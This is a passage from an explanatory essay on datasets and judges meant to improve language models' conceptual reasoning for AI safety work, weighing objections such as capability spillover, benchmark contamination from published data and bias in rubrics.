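Cooper and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, argue that improving models' conceptual reasoning could be especially valuable. They observe that models learn best where data are plentiful and feedback is reliable, so they lag on questions that only argument can settle. Much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI involves such questions, including how to govern AI systems and prevent failures of cooperation between them. Once models can do this work as well as human experts, they could produce far more of it than people do. It therefore matters whether models reach that point before or after they acquire dangerous capabilities, and selectively improving the relevant skills could help them reach it sooner.

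*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* presents this work as part of a strategy of "differential acceleration", which means speeding up the skills most likely to do good. It cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 proposal to use AI specifically for AI safety. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* adds the practical reason that producing small amounts of data is one of the main things researchers can do where no verifiable reward exists. It cites related discussions by Carlsmith, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Forethought.

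One objection is that better argumentation is a general capability. A model that can find the weak premise in a safety proposal can probably find one in a business plan or a political opponent's speech. Scores on LMCA have also correlated fairly closely with models' general abilities. Evidence of transfer strengthens the objection, because a skill that transfers to more domains helps safety less selectively. Supporters can reply that the data need only help safety work more than dangerous work. The disagreement depends on whether they do, which none of the training experiments above measured.

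AI companies may also produce such data without outside help. Scale AI, the company behind PRBench and ResearchRubrics, sells training data to AI developers. Cooper and colleagues already expect models to start approaching the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027, so outside data might speed progress up by only a few months. Those months could still matter if dangerous capabilities are advancing quickly. Commercial suppliers also have less reason to cover decision theory than law or finance. But when the team announced LMCA's early version, only a small minority of its examples concerned AI safety or decision theory.

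Publishing the data creates another problem, because a test becomes unreliable once developers train on it. Akyürek and colleagues released all 1,100 PRBench tasks and kept a separate private set to detect models that had seen them. In 2026, Plesner and colleagues trained on 225 of the legal tasks and 269 of the finance tasks. They tested on other tasks from the same collection, so memorised answers could not raise the scores, but familiarity with how its authors write rubrics still could.

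The LMCA team has shared its data more cautiously, initially offering about 500 of more than 1,000 rated critiques, mainly to people and organisations it knew or could easily assess. This helps to keep LMCA usable as a test in projects such as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, but it also means fewer outsiders can examine the ratings or train on them.

Widely used data can turn one group's judgement into a standard. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* warns that developers may treat the cultural or institutional biases in a rubric as objective. Each source has its own biases. LMCA mostly records one researcher's opinions, ResearchQA favours what leading journals publish, and RubricHub inherits the preferences of a few companies' models. Written criteria are at least easier to inspect and dispute than the preferences inside a reward model. The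 survey recommends involving more people in writing rubrics and creating formal ways to challenge and revise them.
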